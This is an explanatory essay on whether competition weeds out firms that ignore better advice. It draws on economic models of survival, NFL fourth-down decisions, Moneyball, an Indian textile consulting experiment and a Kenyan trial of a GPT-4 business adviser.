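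In Bouchaud and Farmer's market, people die at the same rate whatever they believe, while in Luo's industry firms close only when they lose money. Each well-suited newcomer that stays pushes prices down a little, until any badly suited newcomer loses money as soon as it enters. With exit rates that far apart, firms that decide well can dominate the industry even if most newcomers decide badly. If only 1 percent of entrants defer, but one in a thousand of them closes each year while every other firm closes within a year, deferring firms make up 91 percent of the industry.

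In Luo's model, too, firms survive only if they choose the best output and also have the most efficient technology and the most favourable demand. A firm that made every decision perfectly would still close if its product were less popular than its rivals'.

Syverson cites a 2006 study in which Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retailing came from less efficient single-store firms closing and branches of national chains replacing them. A new branch uses its head office's methods from the start, so a chain that follows good advice can spread it to every town it enters without persuading local shopkeepers.

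Even so, weak shops did not disappear. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the productivity gap between the least productive stores and those in the middle widened in US retail from 1987 to 2017. The weakest stores may have had customers with no better shop nearby, or new weak stores may have opened as fast as old ones closed.

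## When survival rewards something other than following the best advice

Owners usually want advice that makes them richer, but following it can also make their firm more likely to fail. The claim that competition removes firms that ignore better advice assumes this does not happen. Economists have found several ways it can, even in markets where nothing protects a badly run firm.

### Paying the owners and staying in business

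Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a firm with random earnings. Earnings add to the firm's capital, losses reduce it, and the owner decides how much to pay out. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value today of everything the firm pays out before it fails, because investors gain nothing from earnings they never receive.

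An owner who maximises profit in this sense pays out nothing while capital is below a critical level, and immediately pays out anything above it. Each extra pound kept in the firm reduces the risk of ruin, but this protection is worth less as the reserve grows. At the critical level, a pound is worth as much to the owner inside the firm as outside it. Capital therefore never rises above that level, and a long enough run of losses can always use it up. The risk in any one year may be small, but because it never goes away, the firm is certain to fail eventually.

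Suppose Arden, the wholesaler that follows its forecast, earns £4 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of £10 million, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Dutta and Radner's formulas give a critical level of about £41 million. Starting at that level, Arden would last 73 years on average. If the standard deviation were £5 million, the critical level would be £19 million and Arden would last about 370 years on average, so failure can be certain but very far off.

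Suppose Arden, starting with the same £41 million, pays out a fixed £3 million a year and keeps the rest. Its reserve tends to grow, and it has a 56 percent chance of never failing. But this policy is worth only about £50 million to the owners today, compared with £80 million for the policy that is certain to end in failure, so an adviser working for the owners would recommend that one.

Better advice about ordering still helps a firm survive. Brook, which overrules its forecast, earns only £3 million in an average year. If it also paid out £3 million a year, its reserve would not tend to grow, and it would be certain to fail. Brook could match Arden's 56 percent chance of surviving by paying out £2 million. It would then be more likely to last for ever than Arden would be if it followed the best advice on both orders and dividends.

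Cautious owners also need investors. Dutta and Radner show that a cautious firm can raise money if it is more productive than the least productive firm that investors fund. Suppose investors can get £1.20 of expected payouts for every £1 they invest elsewhere, and a firm could produce £1.50 from the same £1. The owner can give investors four fifths of the payouts and leave his own fifth in the firm as a reserve. But if there are enough equally productive firms to use all the available money, investors will fund only owners who maximise profit.

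New firms do not change the long-run result. Suppose that each year nine profit-maximising firms open, which last 73 years on average, along with one firm that does not maximise profit and never fails. The number of profit maximisers levels off at about 660, while the number of permanent firms grows by one a year. Eventually almost no firms in business maximise profit, but in this example the permanent firms take about 660 years to make up half the total.

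The result assumes that every plan open to the firm carries some risk, that extra capital adds less to average yearly earnings than the interest it could earn elsewhere, and that nobody refills an empty reserve. If investors would refill it at a constant, affordable cost, a profit-maximising firm could survive any number of crises. Dutta and Radner argue that it would still fail if each rescue cost more than the last, because at some point closing would be cheaper than another rescue.

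Dutta and Radner also considered what happens if others can copy the most productive firm. If there is any delay in copying, cautious owners can remain. Investors put all their money into profit-maximising firms only if copying is instant and unlimited. Takeovers could weaken the result too, since a firm with a lot of cash is an attractive target. Dutta and Radner expect the threat of takeover to limit hoarding without ending it, provided that takeovers are expensive enough. They did not settle what happens when firms also compete for customers.

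Counting firms can also mislead about which firms are winning. Dutta and Radner cite a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber the others, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### Optimists who outlast accurate investors

Investors with accurate beliefs can similarly disappear because they take more money out than their rivals do. The theorems that favour accurate traders assume complete markets. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* how accurate traders can lose when some bets are unavailable.

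Suppose people can save only by buying one company's shares. Optimists expect a return of 10 percent a year, and their buying pushes the price so high that the shares return only 2 percent. An accurate investor who thinks saving is worthwhile only at 5 percent or more sells some of his shares and spends the money. The optimists are disappointed every year, but they keep saving and end up owning almost everything. The accurate investor could have made money from their mistake if a complete set of bets had been available. Because it isn't, his best choice is to spend more now and own less later, so he vanishes from the market without having made a mistake by his own standards.

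Overconfidence can also help an investor by making him take more risk. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns than accurate ones because they take more risk. But higher average returns don't guarantee survival, as Blume and Easley point out in their 2007 review, because survival depends on how fast wealth grows. In 1991 De Long and his colleagues argued that overconfident traders' wealth could also grow faster than that of accurate traders.

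Suppose shares beat the interest rate by 4 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A cautious investor who knows this might put a quarter of his wealth into shares. The table shows how investors with the same attitude to risk but different beliefs would do if none of them affected prices.

| Believed advantage of shares | Wealth in shares | Long-run growth above the interest rate |
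|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.0% |
| 4% (correct) | 25% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 16% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 28% | 175% (with borrowing) | 0.9% |
| 36% | 225% (with borrowing) | −1.1% |

The accurate investor dislikes swings in value, so he chooses a smaller holding than the one that grows fastest. An investor who believes that shares are four times as rewarding as they really are chooses the fastest-growing holding because of that mistake.

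Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, objected that mistaken traders affect prices even when they have little wealth. In their model, an accurate trader and a mistaken one trade a share and a bond, and spend nothing until a final date. If both value each doubling of wealth equally, the mistaken trader always ends up with almost none of the wealth. If both are more cautious than that, the same happens to a mistaken trader who is pessimistic or extremely optimistic about the share, but a moderate optimist ends up with almost all the wealth.

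"Moderate" includes large errors here. Given the caution and volatility in one of Kogan and colleagues' examples, an optimist wins even if he overestimates yearly dividend growth by as much as 26 percentage points. They note, though, that mistaken traders disappeared in earlier models where people spent money along the way. Their economy can also grow without limit, while the theorems showing that accurate traders win assume that it can't.

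Firms probably behave similarly when their owners are cautious. If an accurate adviser tells a founder that a new warehouse has an even chance of paying off, the founder might not build it. An overconfident rival who builds ten may grow faster on average, as long as the failures do not bankrupt him.

A trader who has lost nearly all his money can still influence prices. In an example added to a later draft of their paper, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) describe a trader with hardly any money who spends it on claims that pay out mainly when the economy does very badly. Other investors badly need money in those conditions, so his few purchases raise the price of the claims enough to halve the value of shares relative to bonds. An actor may therefore lose most of its wealth long before it loses its influence.

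### Efficient firms that lose to steadier ones

The price swings that arise as capital moves between firms can drive out the most efficient ones. In an extreme case from Blume and Easley's 2002 paper, four firms use the same material to make two products. In the version below, the products are garden tables and sets of chairs, which customers want in roughly equal numbers.

| Firm | Tables from one unit of material | Sets of chairs from one unit of material | What £1 becomes after two years |
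|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 75p |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 56p |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 81p |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 99p |

Firms 1 and 2 are the efficient ones because dividing material between them produces more of both products than firm 3 or firm 4 can make from the same amount. But each firm can buy only as much material as its own past sales pay for. If firm 1 has had a good year, it makes too many tables, and their price collapses while chairs become scarce and expensive. Firm 2 then profits, makes too many chairs the next year, and loses its gains.

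The last column shows the effect of such swings, assuming that tables sell for £1.90 and chairs for 20p in one year, that the prices swap in the next, and that a unit of material costs £1. Firm 1 nearly doubles its money and then loses most of it. Firm 4 does better over the two years because it sells a fair amount of both products and so never does very well or very badly.

When customers can easily replace one product with the other, prices barely fluctuate and the efficient firms win. When customers want both products strongly enough, only firms 3 and 4 survive in Blume and Easley's simulations. An entrant who then discovers firm 1's method and starts with a third of the industry's capital loses all of it.

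Each of these firms earns as much as it can from its own method at the prices it faces. A consultant who measured output per unit of material would correctly recommend firm 1's method over firm 3's, but a client who followed that advice would go bankrupt. The problem would disappear if firms 1 and 2 merged and shared their money sensibly, or if investors who foresaw the price swings moved money to whichever of the two was about to do well. The case is therefore most relevant to industries where outside finance is hard to get.

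### Hurting a rival more than oneself

A firm can improve its chances against its rivals by doing something that lowers its own profit, if it lowers theirs by more. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called this spiteful behaviour and argued that it undermines Friedman's claim that maximising profit sums up what a firm needs to survive. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

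In the earlier example of two firms with costs of £40 a unit, where the price in pounds is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, each firm makes 20 units and earns £400. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one produces 30 units, the price falls to £50. That firm earns £300, but its rival earns £200.

If each firm also has fixed costs of £250, the overproducing firm makes £50 and its rival loses £50. The rival would do best to cut its output to 15 units, but it would still lose £25, while the overproducing firm would then make £200. A rival that always followed profit-maximising advice would accept this loss and might eventually close, leaving the other firm with a monopoly.

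*Economic Darwinism* (Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen, 2006) models this over many rounds. In the model, newcomers with arbitrary habits eventually replace the firms with the lowest profits, and firms occasionally experiment. In the long run, the firms produce so much that the price falls to the cost of the last unit. With the numbers above, that means 30 units each, a price of £40 and no profit before fixed costs. If either firm then produced more or less, it would earn less than its rival.

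Paying managers for beating each other can have the same effect. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot* (2025) compares two firms that maximise profit with two that compete for a fixed prize, and finds that the contest drives both firms' profits to zero. Customers gain because they get more of the product at a lower price.

Selection does not always drive profits so low. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen also studied firms whose products differ slightly and cost nothing to make. Two such firms would together earn the most if both charged £1. They would charge 80p if each maximised its own profit, but selection brings the price down to about 67p, still well above cost.

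Spite helps a firm survive only when the firm is large enough to affect the price and its survival depends on doing better than rivals rather than on covering its own costs. A wholesaler with one percent of the market cannot hurt the others much. But in an industry with a few large firms, a client may be less likely to survive if its adviser maximises its profit than if the adviser maximises its lead over rivals.

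### When everyone follows the same adviser

A forecast can lose its value when everyone who follows it orders at once, as the factories' rush charges showed. It can also leak to firms that never paid for it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if market prices revealed everything that well-informed traders knew, nobody would gain by paying for information. Suppose several wholesalers order early whenever their forecast predicts a hot summer, and the factories raise their prices in response. Brook can then guess the forecast from the price list instead of buying it.

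Firms that pay for advice do not necessarily drive out firms that don't. In a 2005 model based on Grossman and Stiglitz's, Emanuela Sciubba showed that uninformed traders survive when informed traders have to pay for their information.

Advice that every firm follows can also spread one error across the whole industry. Suppose a wholesaler relying on its own judgement orders the wrong stock one year in five, while the forecast is wrong only one year in ten. A wrong order costs a wholesaler £1 million if most others got theirs right, because it can swap stock with them, and £5 million if they all made the same mistake.

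| What the other wholesalers do | Yearly cost of errors if a firm follows the forecast | Yearly cost if it uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use their own judgement | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Follow the forecast | £500,000 | £280,000 |

Following the forecast is better than relying on a buyer when few firms do it, but worse when they all do, even though the forecast is still wrong only half as often as any buyer. If each wholesaler had £4 million in reserve, a single bad forecast would close every firm that followed it, while a wholesaler that ignored it would have a four in five chance of holding the right stock that year.

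Firms that use the same AI model could be in the same position. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when employers choose from the same applicants, sharing one algorithm can make their hiring worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. Using different models may not help much. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong on one set of test questions.

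Markets may also eliminate the variety of forecasts that would keep their errors small. Suppose one forecaster predicts sales 4 percent too low and another 6 percent too high. Their average is only 1 percent too high, but if traders who follow the more accurate forecaster end up with all the money, the market's forecast will be 4 percent too low. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of standard selection models. It lets some traders' beliefs depend partly on the market consensus and looks for conditions under which opposite errors can keep cancelling out.

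A rare shared error is more dangerous than a common one because competition may remove the dissenters before it happens. Suppose the forecast is wrong only once in fifty years. A firm that follows it when everyone else does too loses £100,000 a year to errors, compared with about £216,000 for a firm that uses its own judgement. The chance of no shared error in twenty years is about two in three, and twenty years may be long enough for the followers to take the dissenters' customers. If the forecast then fails, every remaining wholesaler will have ordered the wrong stock.

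## Copying rivals and replacing managers

A wholesaler that sees a rival prosper by following a forecast can subscribe to the same forecast next month. If enough wholesalers do so, the whole industry can come to follow forecasts without any firm closing. Owners can also make a firm follow a forecast by dismissing a purchasing director who refuses to, and a bank can do it by refusing to renew a loan until the firm changes how it orders.

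### Why managers copy

Alchian thought firms had good reasons to copy one another. Managers rarely have a clear test of a good decision. They have to weigh many uncertain factors while conditions keep changing, and they cannot rely on trial and error to find the best course. But they know they must outdo their actual competitors, so copying a visibly successful one is a sensible substitute for working out the best plan. Alchian regarded conventional mark-ups and standard accounting ratios as copies of past successes that had become rules.

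Copying also protects a manager from blame. Alchian observed that people who break with custom are seen as innovators if they succeed and as reckless if they fail.

Suppose Brook's purchasing director orders the wrong stock one year in five when she uses her own judgement, and would do so one year in ten if she followed the forecast. After a bad year, Brook's owners dismiss her 10 percent of the time if she did what all the other wholesalers did, and 50 percent of the time if she did something none of them did.

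| What the other wholesalers do | Her yearly risk of dismissal if she follows the forecast | Her yearly risk if she uses her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All use their own judgement | 5% | 2% |
| All follow the forecast | 1% | 10% |

Even if a wholesaler's manager knows that the forecast is wrong half as often as she is, her job is safer if she ignores it while no other wholesaler uses it. If the owners' tolerance for mistakes rises in proportion to the share of rivals doing the same as she does, following the forecast becomes safer once a quarter of the other wholesalers follow it. Fear of blame therefore discourages managers from adopting the better method until it reaches that share, then leads them to adopt it quickly.

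In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike for reasons that may have little to do with efficiency. Some conform because a government or funder they depend on requires it. Others are unsure what works and imitate organisations that look successful or respectable. Professionals with the same training also carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. A study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, published the same year, fits this account. It covered the spread of civil service hiring rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. A city's own characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the rules in the early years but not later, when cities seem to have adopted them because people had come to expect them of any well-run city.

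The first firms to follow an adviser are better evidence that the advice works than the last ones, which may only be avoiding the embarrassment of being different.

### What copying requires

A firm can copy a rival's method only if it can see the method, connect it with the rival's success and afford to adopt it.

When all three hold, copying can work much faster than growth. Arden has a 58 percent chance of growing faster than Brook in any one year. Suppose an industry contains many firms like each of them, and every firm looks at one randomly chosen rival each year and adopts its method if the rival grew faster. Firms that ignore the forecast will switch in 58 percent of their encounters with followers, and followers will switch in 42 percent of theirs. This 16-point difference works like a growth gap of 16 percent a year. The share of firms ignoring the forecast would fall from 50 to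 10 percent in about 14 years, compared with 110 years if followers gained share only by growing faster. If each firm looked at a rival once every five years, this would take about 70 years.

The calculation assumes that a firm knows which method its rival uses. Brook can see Arden's new vans but not its ordering rules, so it might copy the vans. Even if Brook obtained Arden's written rules, they might not describe what Arden's buyers actually do, which is what Winter meant by the true routine.

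Looking only at the most successful firms also makes it easy to overlook the risk they took. Suppose 80 of 100 wholesalers order heavily for the summer and 20 order cautiously. Ten of the 80 have a superb year and 30 close, while the cautious firms all make modest profits. A newcomer who copies the ten most successful firms will order heavily, and will be three times as likely to close as to have a superb year.

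Cost can also rule out copying. The forecast is worth £1 million a year to a wholesaler with sales of £100 million, and perhaps £100,000 to one a tenth the size. If a subscription costs £150,000, the smaller firm is right not to buy it.

### Boards, lenders and insurers

A board can change how a firm makes decisions by replacing its chief executive. In principle, a board should judge a chief executive after allowing for conditions that affect the whole industry, since the executive did not cause them. Jenter and Kanaan (2015) tested whether boards do this in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, using 3,365 chief executive departures between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability that a board would force out its chief executive doubled. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that studies of the 1970s and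 1980s had found that boards did allow for such shocks, so the practice may have changed.

If 2 percent of chief executives lost their jobs each year in a booming industry and 4 percent in a slump, half of the dismissals in the slump would be due to the slump. Boards might still have a reason to dismiss more people in a slump, because hard times can expose weak managers. But dismissals that depend so much on luck only roughly separate good decision-makers from bad ones. They also weaken the protection that Alchian saw in copying rivals, because a chief executive who made the same mistake as everyone else can still lose the job when the whole industry suffers.

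A manager who takes over during a slump is likely to be in charge when performance recovers, and any adviser the manager brings in may get the credit.

Dismissals do more good in some circumstances, such as after a sudden increase in competition. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* examines industries where large tariff cuts caused one. Boards became more likely to force out chief executives, and quicker to do so over poor results. Firms that forced out their chief executives then improved relative to similar firms that did not. These firms survived, and competition seems to have improved them by making their boards less patient.

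Lenders can intervene well before a firm fails. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi found in 2012 that between 10 and 20 percent of American non-financial companies reported breaking a financial condition of a loan each year. Afterwards the companies invested less, paid out less to shareholders and were more likely to replace their chief executive, and their results improved. After such a breach, a bank could also insist that the company adopt a forecasting system.

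Insurers and banks are also better placed than owners to learn which methods work. Suppose firms make an insurance claim in 12 percent of years if they ignore a safety adviser and in 10 percent if they follow its advice. No owner could detect that difference in a career, but an insurer with 5,000 clients of each kind would probably see it in a year. If the average claim were £100,000, a fair surcharge for ignoring the advice would be only £2,000 a year, which many owners would pay to keep deciding for themselves. If insurers instead refused to cover firms that ignored the advice, nearly all firms would follow it, even though it was only slightly better.

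### Football coaches on fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, the coach usually orders a kick, either at the goal for three points or far downfield so that the opponent starts a long way back. He can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if that fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

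Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used the first quarters of 732 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000 to work out when teams do better by going for it on fourth down than by kicking. He estimated the average value, in points, of having the ball at each place on the field, then valued kicks by where they left the two teams. Teams went for it too rarely for him to measure its value directly, so he estimated it from third-down plays.

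A team on fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line can kick for an almost certain three points, or try for a touchdown, which is worth about seven points and succeeds about three times in seven. Both choices average three points, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent near its own goal line, while a score gives the opponent the ball in a much better position. Romer calculated that trying for the touchdown would be worthwhile even with an 18 percent chance of success, and that at the actual odds it raises the chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

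Across the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was the better choice. They rarely went for it when kicking was better. If coaches had been acting on knowledge of their players that averages miss, the attempts they chose should have gone unusually well. Romer checked 1,338 attempts from all parts of the game and found that they went almost exactly as the third-down figures predicted.

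Competition for coaching jobs did not correct this, although coaches earned about $3 million a year and clubs replaced more than a fifth of them annually. Better fourth-down decisions would have added only about 2.1 percentage points to the chance of winning a game, or slightly more than one win every three seasons. That was too little for owners to reliably identify better decision-makers from the league table. If two clubs were identical except that one made those better decisions, the formula used to compare Arden with Brook implies that the club would need about 190 seasons to have a 95 percent chance of having won more games.

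Clubs do not go out of business for losing, either. The league's clubs share their television income, and the one that finishes last plays again the next year. The third and fourth conditions both failed, so selection had almost no effect.

Teams took a long time to adopt this advice. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol had reached a similar conclusion about decisions near the opponent's goal in 1978. Michael Lewis wrote for ESPN in 2006 that Romer's paper had been available online for more than four years. Yet teams went for it on fourth down 456 times in 2004 and 451 times in 2014, according to Fox Sports, and then 766 times in 2024.

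Those totals include attempts by desperate teams near the end of games, so a better measure of deference is how often coaches go for it when a statistical model clearly favours doing so. In the league's own model, a case is clear if going for it adds at least 2 percentage points to the chance of winning. The NFL's *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* reports that teams went for it in 31 percent of these cases in 2017 and 53 percent in 2020. In the first nine weeks of 2021 the figure was 55 percent, or 147 of 268 chances, according to a midseason review by the NFL. By 2020, about 18 years after Romer's paper appeared and about 40 years after Carter and Machol's, coaches went for it in most clear cases.

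Some analysts doubted that the advantage would last. Aaron Schatz, who edited the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American that opponents would change how they defended if a team went for it often. So far this largely has not happened. Teams succeeded on 46 percent of attempts in 2014 and 57 percent in 2024.

*Analytics, have some humility* raises a better objection, that the models' estimates are less certain than their users suppose. The 2023 paper recommends a choice only when the estimates support it with confidence. It still found coaches from 2018 to 2022 too cautious by that stricter standard.

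The Los Angeles Rams show that a club can start following better advice without changing its coach. From 2017 to 2024, under Sean McVay, the Rams went for it on fourth down less than 30 percent of the time when doing so would add at least one percentage point to their chance of winning, the lowest rate in the league. In 2025, still under McVay, they did so just under 60 percent of the time, according to the club's own article on the change. The club had hired a game management specialist before the 2024 season and another before the 2025 season, after the first one left. The Rams also won a Super Bowl, the league's championship game, during the years when they ranked last.

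By 2025 few NFL clubs completely ignored the advice of fourth-down models. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* found that from 2021 to 2025 every club's decisions matched PFF's model on between 71.6 and 81.2 percent of fourth downs. Many of those decisions were easy ones on which coaches had always agreed. The Seattle Seahawks went for it least often but had the second-highest rate of agreement, because the model often recommended kicking in their situations.

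Romer had proposed a test of why coaches were so cautious. If they disliked putting the game at risk, their behaviour would not change, but if they were misjudging the odds, better data and computers would gradually correct them. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) inferred from nine seasons of decisions that coaches' tolerance for risk had risen everywhere on the field, whatever the team's advantage. This seems to favour the second explanation, but it is also consistent with fear of blame. A coach who wanted only to avoid criticism would kick while every other coach kicked, and start going for it once most of them did.

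The cause of the change is less clear. A 2025 Associated Press article published by Fox Sports dates it to 2017, when aggressive decisions helped Philadelphia win a Super Bowl. If coaches were copying Philadelphia, they ignored a careful analysis of 732 games for over a decade and then followed one team's title, which is much weaker evidence. Most clubs were also hiring statisticians in those years, and either the copying or the hiring could have caused the change on its own.

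### Baseball's undervalued hitters

Baseball clubs changed faster once they noticed their mistake. Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) described how the Oakland Athletics won games cheaply by hiring players whom other clubs undervalued. Clubs paid well for powerful hitters, whom they measured by slugging percentage, the average number of bases a player gains per official turn at bat. They paid little for players who were good at reaching base, including by not swinging at bad throws, a skill measured by on-base percentage. In 2002 Oakland won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, whose players cost about three times as much. Oakland also had excellent pitchers, so its hitters deserve only part of the credit.

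Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested the story with players' statistics and pay from 1999 to 2004. They estimated how much each skill contributed to winning and how much clubs paid for it. Reaching base mattered more for winning than slugging did, but in the first four years the clubs paid for slugging. Their estimates, quoted in *Moneyball Confirmed*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, imply that a player whose slugging percentage was 0.050 higher earned about 11 to 17 percent more. A player whose on-base percentage was 0.050 higher earned between 1 percent less and 7 percent more, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

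The gap closed soon after the book appeared. A later study described by Baseball Prospectus found that on-base percentage generally had no reliable link with pay from 1996 to 2002. From 2003, it predicted the pay of free agents, the players who could sign with any club, in most of the years studied. Statisticians outside the clubs had been praising the skill of getting on base since around 1980, so the gap persisted for about two decades after that and then closed in a year or two.

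Managers who changed jobs carried some of the knowledge with them. In late 2001, Toronto hired an Oakland executive to run its team, and Los Angeles hired another in early 2004. Hakes and Sauer reported suggestive evidence in *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency* that the underpricing shrank as statistical knowledge spread through clubs.

Lewis wrote in 2006 that baseball people had generally dismissed his book *Moneyball*, yet the pay of the players it praised had already risen. A few clubs that adopted its ideas were enough to raise their pay, because players go to the highest bidder. The opinions of most baseball people were therefore a poor guide to the market, and Alchian warned that economists can be misled in the same way by asking businessmen about their intentions.

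No club closed for misjudging hitters. Some clubs followed the better advice, and as more did, the bargains began to disappear, so the others lost less by ignoring it. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* even suggests that a laggard might for a while be better off than clubs that overpay for a fashionable skill. It is unclear from the evidence how long the effect lasted. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation*, reproduced the original results but found that newer data cast doubt on how far they apply to later years.

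### Free advice for Indian textile mills

Sports clubs publish almost everything their competitors need to know, while most firms do not. Starting in 2008, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran an experiment with 17 large Indian firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. They randomly chose 14 plants to receive five months of free advice from an international consultancy, while six control plants received only a one-month assessment. The consultants recommended 38 ordinary practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke and tracking stock.

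The advised plants went from using about a quarter of the practices to nearly two thirds. Bloom and colleagues (2013) estimated that this raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year and profit by about $300,000 a year per plant. At market rates the consulting would have cost about $250,000, so it would have paid for itself in about a year. Within three years the advised firms were also opening more plants.

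The owners could have adopted these practices much earlier. Many had not heard of them, or did not believe they would be profitable, and thought their quality was already good because it matched their neighbours'. Bloom and colleagues concluded that missing information was the main obstacle. They also found that competition had not forced badly managed firms to close, because high tariffs kept out foreign cloth and well-run firms grew slowly. Owners trusted only male relatives with senior jobs, and the number of such relatives predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

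Bloom and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017 and published the results in 2020. The advised plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more of them than the control plants and still performed better. The practices had spread widely to other plants owned by the same firms, but the researchers found little evidence that they had spread from one firm to another.

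After nine years, competition had neither closed the badly managed mills nor led them to adopt better practices. The tariffs and the shortage of trusted managers let them survive without improving, so the fourth condition was not met. Copying failed too, because a mill owner can see a neighbour's cloth in the market but not the defect log used to improve it. The advised plants in the experiment improved because of free consultants, not rivals. A change of manager was among the reasons plants most often gave for dropping a practice. A new manager could bring a better method to a baseball club, but these mills could lose one when a manager left.

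### Fear of falling behind

McVay said his team went for it more often in 2025 partly because of analytics. He also looked at the rest of the league, because "you don't want to be behind the curve". He worried about falling behind even though his club had been behind the curve for eight seasons and had won a championship.

A firm may follow an adviser because it expects its rivals, lenders or customers to punish it for refusing. Suppose a forecast costs £200,000 a year and is no better than the one Brook's purchasing director makes. Brook's owners believe that refusing it carries a 10 percent chance each year of losing customers worth £3 million. That is an expected loss of £300,000 a year, so they subscribe. If the true chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is only £30,000 and they are wasting £170,000 a year. Once they subscribe, they never find out, because they can't see what would have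 happened if they had refused.

If every wholesaler reasons like this, none will refuse, and the trade will have no surviving firm whose example could correct the mistake. One firm confident enough to refuse could change more minds by doing well than any forecast could.

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most firms used AI, but few executives had seen any effect on sales per employee. This fits the pattern of firms copying their rivals. But the executives also expected gains soon, so they may have been investing early and not just copying. The survey cannot separate the two motives.

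Fear leads firms to copy what they think their rivals are doing, which may not be what the better advice recommends. For most of football's history, fear kept coaches kicking on fourth down when going for it was often the better choice. Fear can also lead a firm to buy advice without following it. A wholesaler that subscribes to a forecast to reassure its bank, for example, has no particular reason to follow the forecast when its buyers disagree.

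## Firms and players that follow or override AI advice

Two firms can get the same suggestions from an AI adviser, and one can prosper while the other loses money. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report this result in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, from a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya who ran restaurants, poultry farms, car washes and cybercafés. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. When an owner sent it a question over WhatsApp, it replied with three to five suggestions, the benefits of each and how to carry it out. The other owners received training guides of a kind that people in earlier studies had rarely used.

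The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the following two months. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Owners who had been doing better than the median before the trial earned about 15 percent more than similar owners without the adviser. Those below the median did about 8 percent worse than similar owners without it in the 2024 draft, and nearly 10 percent worse in the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A return to more typical luck cannot explain the split, because it would have affected the owners without the adviser just as much.

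Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, nearly two dozen suggestions each on average, but they acted on different ones. Weak owners were more likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising. The 2026 article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a strong cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a strong car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

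An owner who gets two dozen suggestions cannot simply defer to the adviser. She has to choose among them, which takes some of the judgement she wanted from the adviser. The weaker owners got worse results from the suggestions they chose than they would have from their own judgement, so the first condition failed.

Suppose a strong car wash has 60 percent of a town's trade and a weak one has 40 percent, and using an AI adviser raises the strong one's sales by 15 percent but lowers the weak one's by 10 percent. If both use it, the weak one's share falls to 34 percent. If only the strong one uses it, the weak one's share falls to 37 percent. Competition would favour the strong owner who used the adviser, but among weak owners it would favour those who did not.

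Two months is too short to see whether anyone went out of business, or whether a price cut won customers who stayed. GPT-4 is also much weaker than the models of 2026, and four in five of the owners had never used generative AI. The researchers suggest giving an adviser the owner's accounts and details of the local competition so it can filter out generic ideas. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might also help, and that providing the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant.

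Researchers have since begun similar trials elsewhere. Cirera (2026) plans a final survey in 2027 for *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, which includes benchmarks against other firms to correct owners' overconfidence. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson (2026) is testing an AI mentor that helps owners understand their customers, and Innovations for Poverty Action is working on a pilot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania. One trial with results, *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), measured business plans instead of profits. The 36 students who practised with an AI system scored 7.1 points higher than the 16 who did not.

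### How far people follow

Even when people get a single clear recommendation, they tend to follow it only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees revised a pension portfolio after an AI system recommended either an aggressive or a conservative one. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. Participants who changed their portfolios typically made about half the recommended change, along with other changes unrelated to the advice.

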